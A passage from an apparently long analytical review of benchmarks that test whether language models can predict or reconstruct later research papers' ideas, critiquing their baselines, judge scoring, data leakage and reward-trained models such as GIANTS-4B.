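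Newer models write better proposals, but it's unclear whether those proposals are much closer to the published methods. In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) built a test from 4,760 scientific advances, including 1,141 in AI. They separated each abstract into problem, approach and results, avoided any names the paper coined, and asked models for a method. Each proposal's score is the average of four ratings out of 10 from an LLM judge. GPT-4o scored 3.26 and GPT-5.4 scored 5.04. Most of the gain came from specificity, which rose from 2.9 to 6.2, and novelty, which rose from 2.4 to 4.9. "Alignment" rose only from 2.2 to 3.3.

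Wu and colleagues interpret alignment as closeness to the method the scientists used, but their description of the scoring defines it as whether a proposal addresses the stated problem. If the judge followed that definition, the low figure doesn't measure reconstruction.

GPT-5.4 did much better when it could choose the approach from four options, getting 79.2% correct. Recognising a method is easier than producing one, and the wording of the wrong options can also reveal that they are wrong. Li and colleagues abandoned a multiple-choice version of their test partly because the false options contained remarks about, for example, a dataset that "lacks a balanced representation". On 100 AI advances, people chose correctly 67% of the time and GPT-4o 40%, given the same evidence. Nobody has made this comparison for the open question in SciMON, FrontierScience Bench or this newer test, so an expert's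 score on it is unknown.

One way to give credit for solutions that differ from the paper's is to grade a proposal against requirements. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to extract a research goal from each paper, along with ten things that any valid plan should include. Machine learning experts approved 84% of these requirements. In one example, the goal is to improve the documentation that explains to language models how to use software tools. About half of the requirements repeat the goal. The others include learning by trial and error, exploring a diverse range of uses, and deciding when to stop revising by comparing successive versions. These look like features of the paper's own method, so a plan that used a different method would probably lose points. The goal also specifies revising the documentation repeatedly,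 using feedback from language models' attempts to use the tools, which reveals a large part of the method.

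## Tests that give a few references chosen with hindsight

Some tests give the model a few of the papers that the target paper cites, and the model has to come up with both the problem and the method. The aim is to get closer to how research projects begin. Researchers usually read papers until they notice a gap, or see that a technique from one paper might fix a fault in another, and they rarely have a finished description of the problem at the start.

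The choice of references is a large hint. The authors could have built on any of thousands of papers, and testers can pick out the three or five that mattered only because they have the finished paper. Two large benchmarks, AI Idea Bench 2025 and PreScience, give models references chosen this way. PreScience also includes a separate task that gives some idea of how much the hint helps.

### Five inspiring papers and a topic

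Qiu and colleagues chose 3,495 prominent papers as the targets for AI Idea Bench 2025. They include the top 2% of papers at ICLR 2025 and papers selected as highlights, spotlights or talks at CVPR, ECCV, NeurIPS and ICML in 2024. The rest come from the main programmes of three NLP conferences. All 3,495 papers first became public after GPT-4o's knowledge cutoff in October 2023.

To find the papers that inspired each target paper, the language model DeepSeek V3 listed the ten works cited most often in the target's text. Two experienced researchers then cut each list to the five most plausible sources. They had nearly 35,000 works to consider, so they probably couldn't spend long on each. The system under test reads a summary of the motivation and experiments of each of the five papers, plus a sentence stating the target paper's topic.

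Counting citations tends to select papers that supply tools. One target paper, *MuseChat*, describes a system that recommends music for a video and lets the user refine the choice through conversation. Three of its five inspiring papers introduce a large collection of labelled videos, a model that classifies sounds, and a model that links images with text. The other two are on contrastive learning, which trains a model to tell matching inputs from mismatched ones. All five could supply parts for a music recommender, but none is about recommendation or conversation, so they give a model little basis for proposing either.

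The topic sentence fills the gap by saying that the paper is about "a conversational music recommendation system for videos". According to Qiu and colleagues, earlier systems matched music to a video's content and often ignored what the user liked, and MuseChat addressed this with dialogue. The word "conversational" therefore reveals most of the target idea.

*MindFlow* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) includes another of these topics, for a paper on generating 3D objects, which mentions "structured latent representations, enabling versatile output formats and flexible editing". The 3D paper's contribution is such a representation, a compact encoding of an object that software can decode into several 3D formats and edit piece by piece. A model given this topic already has the main idea and only needs to fill in the details. Two examples can't show how often this happens, but they suggest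 that the test is often closer to the problem descriptions of the previous section than its five references make it look.

### Three scores, and what guessing would get

Each system proposes two ideas per target. Three of the benchmark's scores compare them with the target paper, and DeepSeek V3 is the judge for all three:

- Topic match is a rating from 0 to 5 of how well an idea fits the stated topic.
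- Idea match is a rating from 0 to 5 of how similar an idea is to the target paper's own. As with topic match, only the better of the two ideas counts.
- The multiple-choice test gives the judge an idea and four papers to choose from. One is the target. Two are influential earlier papers that come closest to it, and one is the paper most similar to all the targets in the dataset taken together. The judge picks the option that best fits the idea, and the system passes if either of its two ideas leads the judge to the target.

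The judge scores an idea's motivation (the problem and why it matters) separately from its experiment plan.

Qiu and colleagues tested four idea-generating systems, all running on GPT-4o. AI-Scientist ranks the papers it has read by their relevance to the topic and looks up further literature. AI-Researcher, which comes from Si's study of human and machine ideas, keeps an archive of its earlier ideas, which it criticises and revises. VIRSCI simulates a discussion among a team of scientists. SCIPIP builds a new research background from the papers it reads and the ones it retrieves, but doesn't write a detailed experiment plan. The table gives each score for the motivation, then for the plan.

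| System | Topic match (0–5) | Idea match (0–5) | Multiple choice passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Scientist | 5.00 / 5.00 | 3.59 / 2.73 | 61.1% / 37.8% |
| AI-Researcher | 4.99 / 5.00 | 2.81 / 2.02 | 56.6% / 44.6% |
| VIRSCI | 4.97 / 4.98 | 2.94 / 2.12 | 50.9% / 46.1% |
| SCIPIP | 4.99 / – | 2.44 / – | 59.5% / – |

Every system scores close to 5 on topic match because the topic, such as conversational music recommendation for videos, is part of the input. A system that went off topic could score lower, but none of these did, so the score doesn't help compare them.

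Idea match is more informative, but a score of 3.59 is hard to interpret because the benchmark has no floor baseline, such as the score of a copied reference or of the topic sentence alone. The topic for MuseChat reveals so much that restating it might earn a respectable score for motivation. That would fit the lower scores for experiment plans, since a topic sentence reveals much less about those.

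The multiple-choice results have no row for guessing either, but a short calculation supplies one. If the judge picked one of the four options at random for each of the two ideas, it would miss the target both times with probability 0.75². The system would therefore pass with probability

*1 − 0.75² = 0.4375*

or about 44% of the time. The experiment plans passed between 38% and 46% of the time, so as a group they did no better than guessing. The motivations passed between 51% and 61% of the time, which is better than guessing but less impressive than it sounds. If the two picks were independent, the best result, 61%, would mean that the judge chose the target for only about 38% of individual ideas, where chance is 25%.

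The 44% is an upper estimate of what guessing would achieve. Two ideas from the same system are often alike, and a judge that always picked the same option for both would pass only 25% of the time by chance, so the fair comparison is somewhere between 25% and 44%. The result can also fall below chance, because two of the wrong options are earlier papers very close to the target, and the system may have just read some of them. An idea that mostly recombines its references will make the judge more likely to pick those options.

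This may be what happened to AI-Scientist. Its experiment plans had the highest idea match of any system and the lowest multiple-choice result. A plan that stays close to the references will often resemble the target too, because the target built on the same references. This resemblance raises the similarity score, but when the judge has to choose, the reference may fit the plan better.

Qiu and colleagues also had DeepSeek V3 compare the systems' ideas in pairs on qualities such as innovativeness, importance and clarity, without reference to the target. AI-Researcher won easily, although it was not the system whose ideas came closest to the published ones, and AI-Scientist came third of four.

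### How later studies have used the benchmark

Several teams have since used AI Idea Bench 2025 to show that their systems produce better ideas. Their idea-match scores are higher than the original scores, sometimes much higher, but most of the conditions also differ.

Wang and colleagues tested FlowPIE, a system that searches a collection of documents and improves its ideas over many rounds of selection and recombination. They also reran VIRSCI and SCIPIP with GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model than the original GPT-4o. VIRSCI's idea match rose from 2.94 to 3.95 for motivations and from 2.12 to 3.84 for experiment plans. SCIPIP's rose from 2.44 to 3.68. The weaker generator is unlikely to have caused these increases, but the judge also changed from DeepSeek V3 to GPT-5-mini, and each system had three attempts instead of two. FlowPIE scored 4.44 for motivations and 3.85 for plans, so it had an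 advantage over VIRSCI for motivations but almost none for plans. Because the test setup changed, neither FlowPIE score is comparable with those in the original table.

The multiple-choice test also changed in Wang and colleagues' version. The system's own idea is now one of the four options, and the judge picks the best one. FlowPIE's 78% for motivations therefore measures how often a language model prefers FlowPIE's idea to three published papers, and doesn't show whether FlowPIE found the target idea.

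The original benchmark relied on papers matched to one model's knowledge cutoff, and that match doesn't hold for newer models. Wang and colleagues tried two small models with downloadable weights, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, in place of GPT-4o-mini. They give the models' release dates, September and July 2024, but not their cutoffs, and many of the target papers were public by then. With these models, SCIPIP's idea match rose slightly, from 3.68 to 3.80 and 3.82, while FlowPIE's fell from 4.15 to 3.87 and 3.89. The small models might have scored this well partly because they had seen the target papers. The judge might also not distinguish well between strong and weak ideas in this range.

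FlowPIE's documents could also leak ideas from the target papers, because they are 16,050 American patents published between October and December 2025, well after those papers. Wang and colleagues compared the patents with the targets by embedding similarity and concluded that there was little risk of leakage. Most pairs scored below 0.3, and none came near their threshold of 0.65 for a duplicate. This rules out near-copies, but a patent can still use a technique that the target paper introduced without resembling the paper as a whole.

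The cutoff problem is clearest in *SciDER* (Lin, Luo and colleagues, 2026). They ran their research system on Gemini 2.5 Pro, released in 2025, and on their own trained version of the still newer Qwen-3.6-27B. Nearly all of the benchmark's targets were public before either model existed, so the training data may well have included them. The two versions of the system scored 4.32 and 4.45 on idea match for motivations, and a rival system, InternAgent-1.5, scored 4.62.

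Their table is also hard to use as a ranking. Lin and colleagues describe the baselines as running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the figures for VIRSCI and SCIPIP are identical to the original ones from GPT-4o. Comparing the top of the table with the bottom therefore partly means comparing a 2025 model with a 2024 one. The table's "AI-Researcher" also shares its name with Si's system but is a different one.

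One experiment by Lin and colleagues does hold the system fixed. They scored ideas before and after a search that ranks ideas and rewrites them to be newer, more feasible, more important and more specific. The match with the target rose from 3.64 to 4.06, although the search never had access to the target. The match may have risen because better ideas are closer to what good researchers publish, or because more specific ideas contain more details that could coincide with the target's. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations.

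Their headline gain is in novelty, which the benchmark measures without the target paper. Qiu and colleagues compute an idea's novelty as

*(1 + distance from newer papers) × citations of newer papers / (1 + distance from older papers)*

where "newer" means published after October 3, 2023. As printed, this formula gives an idea a higher score for being close to older work, which is the opposite of what most people mean by novelty. The formula may contain a misprint, but until someone clears that up, a high novelty score on this benchmark is difficult to interpret.

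Liu and colleagues used the same 3,495 papers, 70% to train their system, MindFlow, and the rest to evaluate it. MindFlow learns to choose, for each topic, a combination of thinking styles such as criticising an idea, reasoning by analogy or reversing an assumption. It learns from a language model's comparisons of its ideas with one another. The main evaluation compares its ideas with the published idea instead. On a combined score based on these comparisons, MindFlow got 0.541, compared with 0.305 for simply asking a model for an idea.

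On the one measure of closeness to the published method, MindFlow scored 0.665, only slightly higher than the simple request's 0.642. The measure runs from 0 to 1 and counts the best of several proposals. Training a system to win comparisons made its ideas much more appealing to a judge but hardly any closer to the published method.

Liu and colleagues call this closeness score "effectiveness" and justify the name with a neat argument. The published method is known to work, and it is one of many methods that would. The chance of proposing the published method can therefore be no higher than the chance of proposing some method that works:

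*P(some proposal matches the published method) ≤ P(some proposal works)*

The inequality is right and is a good reason to care about matches, but it applies to the probability of a full match, and 0.665 is an average of partial similarities. A proposal that shares two thirds of a working method may not work at all. The reference ideas also contain errors. In the 3D example, the entry for datasets describes the paper as a theoretical analysis of language models, which must belong to a different target.

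### PreScience

Ajith and colleagues use far more targets and give the model less information. Their PreScience test set contains 52,836 papers that appeared on arXiv between October 2024 and September 2025. They didn't select for prominence, and the papers averaged only 5.8 citations in their first year. Any paper with between one and ten influential references qualifies. The average paper has three and the median is two, so the example about unanswerable questions had unusually many with six. The model also isn't given a topic sentence.

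The benchmark also includes the baselines that AI Idea Bench lacks. The table gives LACER scores, which run from 1 to 10. Its last column rescales them so that copying a random influential reference is 0% and paraphrasing the real abstract is 100%.

| Answer | LACER score | Position between copying and paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Random paper from the same category | 1.27 | below copying |
| Qwen3 8B, fine-tuned | 3.99 | below copying |
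| OLMo 3 7B, fine-tuned | 4.03 | below copying |
| Random influential reference, copied | 4.31 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 4.71 | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.03 | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.04 | 13% |
| o3 | 5.49 | 21% |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.60 | 23% |
| GPT-5 | 5.64 | 23% |
| GPT-5 agent with search | 5.86 | 27% |
| Paraphrase of the real abstract | 10.00 | 100% |

GPT-5's position, for example, is (5.64 − 4.31) / (10 − 4.31), or 0.23. By this measure, GPT-4o added very little to the papers it had read, and GPT-5 added about three times as much. Some of the difference may come from GPT-4o's earlier knowledge cutoff, which left out a year of the field's progress before the first target appeared. The newest models in the table date from late 2025, and the best models of late 2026 could score well above them.

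The percentages are only a rough guide, because the steps of LACER's scale are uneven. It is also hard to tell from an average how often a model succeeds. GPT-5 would average about 5.6 if it scored between 5 and 6 on every paper and never found the target idea. It would get the same average if it scored 4.5 on three quarters of the papers and 9 on the rest, which would mean it nearly found the target idea thousands of times.

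Ajith and colleagues trained the two fine-tuned models on almost 45,000 papers from the year before the test period, which gave them a real chance to learn the task. They still scored lower than a reference copied at random. Both are small, with seven and eight billion parameters, and imitating finished abstracts may have taught them the style of a contribution more than the reasoning that leads to one.

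### What more context adds

To test whether GPT-5 had difficulty because it lacked background, Ajith and colleagues gave it extra material along with the influential references.

| What GPT-5 received | LACER score |
|---|---|
| Influential references only | 5.64 |
| + related papers | 5.59 |
| + the authors' earlier papers | 5.72 |
| + the target's future citation count | 5.37 |
| + related papers and the authors' earlier papers | 5.74 |
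| + all three | 5.61 |
| + search over all the earlier literature, as an agent | 5.86 |

Each score has a margin of error of about 0.06. Related papers, found by a nearest-neighbour search from the references, made no clear difference. The authors' earlier papers helped a little, which is expected because research groups tend to continue their own lines of work. The agent did best, at about three times the cost, but its gain of 0.22 points was much smaller than the 0.93-point gap between GPT-5 and GPT-4o.

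Telling GPT-5 how many citations the target paper would collect in its first year lowered the score by 0.27, which is odd because the information should have been harmless at worst. Ajith and colleagues conclude that GPT-5 can't make use of such a number. Possibly GPT-5 tried to write a paper that deserved that many citations, and so moved away from the most natural next step.

These results suggest that the missing part of the idea usually isn't in another paper that GPT-5 could have read. But every row of the table includes the influential references, so the comparison doesn't show what they contribute. To find out, we would need to know how well a model does when it has to choose its own starting point.

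### Choosing the references without hindsight

A separate PreScience task measures the first half of this. Ajith and colleagues told systems who would write a future paper and had the systems rank all earlier papers in the dataset by how likely the new paper was to build on them. They scored the rankings by R-precision. For a paper with three influential references, this is the share of the system's top three guesses that are correct.

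Ranking papers by how often the authors had cited them before gave an R-precision of 0.05. An AI agent that spent up to 12 hours designing and testing ranking methods reached 0.06. An agent built on GPT-5, tested on 500 of the papers, did best at 0.07, which means that about one in fourteen of its guesses was right.

The systems may have chosen well despite the low figure, because a team could reasonably build on many different papers and its earlier work doesn't determine which. But the figure matters when interpreting the similarity scores. GPT-5 scored 5.64 after someone who had seen the answer picked its reading, and no tested system can reliably pick those papers itself. A research group using GPT-5 to find new projects wouldn't have this help.

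Ajith and colleagues also built a simulation that runs without the help. It starts from the literature as it stood on October 1, 2024, and produces a year of imaginary papers, day by day:

1. It draws a number of papers for the day, based on how many appeared per day in the previous year.
2. For each paper, it draws a team size and predicts which authors will work together.
3. It predicts which earlier papers the team will build on.
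4. GPT-5 writes a title and abstract from those papers.
5. The new papers join the literature, so later ones can build on them.

The team then compared the simulated literature as a whole with the real one. For each month, they took 100 papers, found the ten most similar papers to each, and used LACER to measure how close they were. They repeated the simulation six times. The simulated papers were consistently more alike than real papers from the same months. They also became less novel over the year when compared with everything published so far, but most of this decline disappeared when they were compared only with literature from before the simulation began. This means the simulated papers were increasingly repeating each other rather than drifting back towards old research.

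The similarity seems to come mainly from the step in which GPT-5 writes the idea. The predicted teams and sets of references were more varied than the real ones, but GPT-5 still turned them into similar papers. The comparison is a little unfair, because a single model wrote the whole simulated literature while many thousands of people wrote the real one. The references also came from a fairly simple method that matches authors to papers by their embeddings, and references that fit together badly might lead any writer to generic ideas.

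The sameness also matters for the similarity scores. LACER scores each prediction separately, so repetition doesn't lower a model's score. A model can get a decent average by proposing the most obvious follow-up to whatever it reads, even if many of its proposals are nearly the same paper.

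## Training models to match later papers

Ajith and colleagues fine-tuned two small models on finished abstracts, and both scored lower than a reference copied at random. Other teams have had more success with training, and one used the similarity score as the training signal. The model proposes several ideas, a judge scores how close each one is to the published idea, and training makes answers like the higher-scoring ones more likely. If this works, researchers can also use a benchmark to train models to have better ideas. But a model can also learn to write answers that the judge scores highly for other reasons, so a higher score after training isn't enough to show that its ideas have improved.

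### Two parent papers

GIANTS, which He-Yueya and colleagues published in April 2026, uses 17,839 target papers from arXiv, each with at least two citations. Google's Gemini models prepared each test item in four steps:

1. Gemini 2.5 Flash reads the target paper and names its two parent papers.
2. The same model explains what combining them makes possible.
3. It summarises each parent paper, since two full papers would make the input too long and expensive.
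4. Gemini 3 Pro rewrites the explanation as a standalone insight that doesn't mention the target paper. This is the target idea.

The model under test reads the two summaries and tries to write the insight.

The target idea can be a technique or design choice rather than the paper's main contribution, because under the instructions for the first step the combination "does not need to be the main insight." A model can therefore score well by reconstructing a minor part of the paper. The instructions also require exactly two parents, even if the paper had one obvious predecessor or several. He-Yueya and colleagues accept that most research has more than two sources and that citations don't always show what influenced a paper.

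They don't report asking the target papers' authors whether Gemini had chosen the right parents. In *IdeaAnchor*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked authors about a similar process, in which a language model lists five to seven influential earlier works. Authors replied about 20 papers and were satisfied with the lists for 16. The lists contained about 94% of the works that the authors credited, although reviewing a ready-made list may have made them more likely to agree. Language models can apparently find most of a paper's main sources, but picking the two that matter most is harder.

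### Scores before training

He-Yueya and colleagues trained on 10,335 computational linguistics papers from before July 2023. They tested on 7,504 later papers from eight fields: computer science, economics, electrical engineering, mathematics, physics, quantitative biology, quantitative finance and statistics.

Qwen3-4B, an open model with four billion parameters, scored 4.75 out of 10 before any special training. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 4.65 and Gemini 3 Pro 4.43, although both are much larger and many of the test papers came out before their knowledge cutoffs. He-Yueya and colleagues conclude that bigger models aren't automatically better at combining ideas. This doesn't fit well with the PreScience results, in which GPT-5 clearly beat GPT-4o.

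Alternatively, scores between 4 and 5 may be close to the lowest a fluent answer would get. The target idea joins two papers, and the model has summaries of both, so almost any fluent answer that joins them will be on the right topic. GIANTS has no baseline that would settle this, such as the score for copying one of the two summaries.

### Similarity as a reward

In reinforcement learning, a model tries something, receives a score and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. He-Yueya and colleagues used a common version called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) to train Qwen3-4B. For each pair of parents, the model writes eight candidate insights, and Gemini 2.5 Flash scores their similarity to the target idea. GRPO then compares each candidate with the rest of its group:

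*advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation*

If the eight scores are 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, 5, 6 and 8, the mean is 5 and the standard deviation is 1.41, so the best candidate has an advantage of 2.12 and the worst has −1.41. The update makes the text of above-average candidates more likely and that of below-average candidates less likely. A small penalty keeps the model from drifting too far from its original behaviour. Each candidate is compared only with others in its group, so a 5 counts as a success on a hard pair of parents where the other candidates got a 3.

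Training took 400 steps with 64 pairs of parents each, and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 205,000 candidates in total. The model learned only from these scores and was never shown the target ideas. Gemini 3 Pro was the judge for the final test instead, to reduce the risk of rewarding a model that had learned Gemini 2.5 Flash's quirks.

The trained model, GIANTS-4B, scored 5.97, which is 35% higher than Gemini 3 Pro and 26% higher than the untrained Qwen3-4B. The comparison with Qwen3-4B is a better measure of what the training did.

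He-Yueya and colleagues also tried supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce the target insights. This raised the score only to 5.01, or 5.05 when the model also learned from reasoning that Gemini 3 Pro had written to connect the parents to the insight. Supervised fine-tuning pushes a model towards one exact wording even though many others would be as good, whereas reinforcement learning rewards any wording that satisfies the judge.

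The computer science results are similar to the overall ones. "Supervised" in the table means fine-tuning without the added reasoning, and the last column is the gain of GIANTS-4B over Qwen3-4B.

| Test papers | Qwen3-4B | Supervised | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | GIANTS-4B | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 4.50 | 4.75 | 4.45 | 4.14 | 5.50 | 1.00 |
| Machine learning and AI | 4.77 | 4.97 | 4.64 | 4.56 | 5.76 | 0.99 |
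| Vision | 4.28 | 4.59 | 4.11 | 4.14 | 5.52 | 1.24 |
| Robotics | 4.74 | 5.06 | 4.55 | 4.43 | 6.21 | 1.47 |
| Theory | 4.54 | 4.72 | 4.67 | 4.58 | 5.63 | 1.09 |
| Systems | 4.62 | 5.07 | 4.57 | 4.41 | 6.04 | 1.42 |
| Computers and society | 4.87 | 5.31 | 4.40 | 3.82 | 6.05 | 1.18 |
| Human–computer interaction | 4.95 | 5.12 | 4.52 | 4.01 | 6.23 | 1.28 |
| Other computer science | 5.16 | 5.58 | 4.57 | 4.19 | 6.70 | 1.54 |
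| Simple average of the nine | 4.71 | 5.02 | 4.50 | 4.25 | 5.96 | 1.25 |
| All eight fields | 4.75 | 5.01 | 4.65 | 4.43 | 5.97 | 1.22 |

The model was trained only on language papers, but its gain on them was one of the smallest. It improved more in robotics, physics (1.32) and quantitative biology (1.48), so it can't have learned mainly where language research was heading.

Some test papers share a parent with a training paper, which could have raised GIANTS-4B's score. On the 5,294 test papers with no shared parent, GIANTS-4B scored 6.11, Qwen3-4B 4.87 and Gemini 3 Pro 4.57. The gain over Qwen3-4B was about the same as before, and the lead over Gemini 3 Pro was 34%.

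An average score of about 6 still falls short of reconstruction. On the judge's rubric, a strong match starts at 7, and a 5 or 6 means partial overlap, with at least one core mechanism missing or some assumptions that don't match.

### A judge trained on citations

All of these scores depend on the target ideas that Gemini wrote, so He-Yueya and colleagues also used SciJudge-30B, which isn't given the target idea. Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained this model in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* to predict which of two papers has more citations. They used about 720,000 pairs of papers, matched by field and date, and gave the model only titles, abstracts and publication dates. SciJudge-30B picked the more cited paper in 82.7% of test pairs, and in 83.1% of pairs published after its training period. A pick counted only if the model chose the same paper when the order of the two was swapped.

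Tong and colleagues also tested pairs linked to the same researcher and pairs on closely matched topics. Training still improved accuracy by 8 to 12 percentage points, so the judge doesn't rely only on an author's fame or a topic's popularity.

SciJudge-30B chose GIANTS-4B's insight over Qwen3-4B's in 68% of comparisons, after He-Yueya and colleagues excluded those where its choice depended on the order of the two insights. Both insights came from the same two parent papers, so a more fashionable topic can't explain much of the difference. This is good evidence that the training did more than make the answers resemble Gemini's text.

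SciJudge's preference is weaker evidence that the ideas themselves are better. The model was trained on the abstracts of finished papers, whereas these insights are short statements about research that nobody has done. Clearer writing could account for part of the preference. Two doctoral students who rated 15 pairs of insights found GIANTS-4B's conceptually clearer but about as complex to carry out. Citations are also an imperfect measure of value because some important papers attract few at first, as Tong and colleagues acknowledge.

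Tong and colleagues used a smaller version of their judge as a reward to train an idea generator called SciThinker. On GIANTS, SciThinker-4B scored well below GIANTS-4B, even when it was given both parent papers. Learning to write ideas that score highly with a citation judge apparently doesn't teach a model to match published ones. But SciThinker had learned to write a title and abstract for a follow-up to a single paper, and this difference in format may have lowered its score.

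### The nearest of many later papers

GIANTS rewards a match with only one paper. *Learning to Predict Future-Aligned Research Proposals with Language Models* (March 2026) gives credit for matching any of many later papers. Its cases come from the main machine learning conferences, with 2,823 training cases from NeurIPS and ICLR in 2024 and 819 test cases from NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR in 2025.

In each case, the model receives a research question extracted from the target paper and up to five of the paper's references. It writes a proposal with a hypothesis, a method, claims of novelty and an experiment plan. An embedding search finds the ten 2025 papers most similar to the proposal, and GPT-4.1-mini rates how close the proposal is to each. The Future Alignment Score (FAS) is the highest of the ten ratings, which the team reports on a scale up to 100:

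*FAS = 10 × max similarity(proposal, paper), over the ten retrieved papers*

The team chose the maximum because an average would favour vague proposals that are slightly similar to everything. But random error in the ratings inflates the maximum. If ten papers were equally close to a proposal and the judge's ratings varied randomly with a standard deviation of half a point, the highest rating would be about 0.8 points too high on average, which would add about 8 points to FAS. FAS also has no floor baseline.

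FAS is used here only for evaluation, and the training was supervised. GPT-4.1 rewrote each training paper as a proposal, and GPT-5 wrote reasoning that leads from the references to the proposal. In the best version, the model reasons before each main part of the proposal instead of once at the start.

| What the model received or learned | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
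| Untrained, references only | 52.4 | 52.9 | 51.3 |
| Untrained, question only | 60.0 | 63.3 | 62.6 |
| Untrained, question and references | 62.1 | 63.6 | 63.0 |
| Trained on proposals | 64.1 | 65.3 | 65.1 |
| Trained on proposals and stepwise reasoning | 65.3 | 66.5 | 69.7 |

The largest gain was 10.6%, from 63.0 to 69.7. The trained 14B model's proposals averaged 438 words, down from 510 before training, so longer proposals can't explain the gain. In one case, the target paper picks a type of reasoning, such as deduction or analogy, to suit each problem. The untrained model suggested a loose collection of graphs, debates between models and simulated worlds, and scored 3 for its method. The trained model proposed steering a model towards particular types of reasoning and coordinating the results, and scored 7.

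Adding the references to the question raised the untrained 14B model's score by only 0.4 points. Most of the score therefore comes from the question, which somebody wrote using the finished paper.

The trained model seems to depend on the references much more. Removing all the background papers, nearly four of the five on average, lowered its FAS by 6.6 points, but removing only the benchmark and dataset papers, usually one or two, lowered it by 6.1. Either drop cancelled almost all of the gain from training. If missing information caused the loss, removing most of the list should have lowered the score much more than removing one or two papers. The model had nearly always been given five papers, so the unfamiliar input may have caused much of the drop.

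Human readers favored the trained model less than the FAS results would suggest. On 60 research questions, they preferred the trained model's proposal 31 times and the untrained model's 26 times, with three ties. Counting each tie as half a win gives the trained model a win rate of 54.2%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 41.7% to 66.1%, so there may be no real difference.

The team also had a coding agent carry out two of the proposals. One has a model try several types of reasoning and choose among the answers. This method solved 50 of 100 competition mathematics problems, two more than the best comparison method, but needed almost three times as many calls to the model.

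### Synthesis or house style

He-Yueya and colleagues believe that GIANTS-4B learned a general way to combine ideas. But they used Gemini models for every step, from choosing the parent papers to the main judging. GIANTS-4B may have learned the style and level of generality of Gemini's insights without getting better at working out what follows from two papers.

A model could learn to make one concrete claim that links its two inputs without getting better at choosing the right claim, and these two improvements are hard to tell apart. In one example, the first parent paper found that very deep networks make reinforcement learning agents much more capable. The second attributed the better performance of larger language models to superposition, which means storing more features than a network has dimensions. Qwen3-4B wrote a long comparison of the two papers. GIANTS-4B proposed that deep agents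 store states, actions and goals in superposition, and that this helps them generalise. GIANTS-4B's answer is more useful because it makes one concrete claim, but that could be all the model learned to do.

Several results count against the simplest version of the rival explanation, that the model just learned the right wording. Supervised fine-tuning on thousands of Gemini's insights should have taught Qwen3-4B the style, yet its score rose by only 0.26. Gemini 3 Pro rewrote the target ideas and judged the answers, but its own answers scored lowest. Two doctoral students compared 30 pairs of insights with the target ideas and rated GIANTS-4B's as closer in 89.7% of pairs, not counting ties. The Gemini judge did so in only 71.4%.

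The supervised result is less decisive than it looks because these runs used the same very low learning rate as the reinforcement learning, so the models may not have fully learned the style. Supervised training worked much better in *IdeaAnchor*, where Chen and colleagues scored ideas against a checklist based on the target paper. The share of checklist items that Qwen3-8B satisfied rose from 10.9% to 21.7% with supervised training and to 24.6% with reinforcement learning. Training on natural science papers also improved the results on machine learning papers, which could mean that the model learned either a general skill or a general format.

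Research on language models as judges suggests how much style could matter. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained small models on text from GPT-4o or Gemini, then had both large models judge them. Each judge favoured the small model trained on its own text, giving it a win rate 23.6% above the average of the two judges' rates. The bias was 8.9% when the judge was a different model from the same series, and 5.2% when the small models learned from a judge's preferences instead of its text. In a separate test, rewriting the answers to remove their style cut the bias from 17.5% to 9.0%.

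GIANTS-4B learned from Gemini's scores, which is closer to learning from preferences. The supervised models learned from Gemini's text, so they should have benefited most from this bias, but they improved only slightly. The comparison is rough because these judges rated general quality, with no target idea to match against.

The repeat evaluation with Qwen3-14B as the judge helps only a little. Qwen3-14B also ranked GIANTS-4B first, by a smaller margin, but it belongs to the same family as the model that He-Yueya and colleagues trained. The target ideas also still came from the same source. It would help to have people, or a model from a third family, rewrite a sample of the targets from the original papers.

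Rewriting ideas in neutral language before scoring them would be another useful control. *TIGER* (Gu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), which trains models to suit the tastes of individual researchers, uses a separate model to do this so that persuasive wording doesn't raise the reward. GIANTS reports no such step. It also doesn't report how the models score when given a few example insights, which would show how much of the gap comes from unfamiliarity with the kind of answer Gemini scores highly.

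In the most informative missing test, which is also the easiest to run, the judge would compare each GIANTS-4B insight with the target idea of a different paper in the same field. If training mainly taught the model to write the right kind of statement, its scores against these wrong targets would rise almost as much as its scores against the correct targets.

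## Tests that give the whole bibliography

When testers pick out the three or five references that mattered, they do part of the model's work. They can avoid this by giving the model everything the target paper cites, so that it has to find the important references among many cited only as background or for comparison. The model still gets some hindsight, because the bibliography comes from the finished paper. If the paper cites three others on data compression, for example, it probably uses compression.

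Chen, Fei and colleagues published a test of this kind, *Reconstruction*, in August 2026. It covers 643 target papers in six fields. The 120 in machine learning are from ICML 2026, and the rest are from Nature journals in astronomy, chemistry, materials, medicine and physics.

### From bibliography to verdict

The machine learning papers are highly selected. According to ICML's *Fact Sheet* (2026), the conference received 24,661 submissions and accepted 6,552. Chen and colleagues started from the titles of 168 papers that ICML had chosen for talks, about one in 147 submissions. The final comparison includes only 120 of them. Losing the other 48 (29%) could bias the results if those papers were unusual, but probably not by much. Even if the best model scored twice as high on them as on the rest, its machine learning score would rise only from 8.2% to about 10.5%, still below its score in any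 other field.

For each target paper, the test works as follows:

1. Chen and colleagues collect the references that they can retrieve and date, and drop any that did not appear before the target paper.
2. They show the model the title and abstract of each remaining reference under an anonymous label. Every model gets the same list and nothing else.
3. The model writes five hypotheses about the target idea, each with a title and a short summary.
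4. Other models give each hypothesis a yes or a no. No model judges its own hypotheses.

Seven models took part, so each hypothesis got six verdicts in the main comparison. A paper's match rate is the share of those verdicts that were yes, and a field's match rate is the average over its papers. Chen and colleagues also report success@5, which counts papers instead of hypotheses. For each judge, it is the share of papers with at least one yes among the five hypotheses, and the published figure is the average over the judges.

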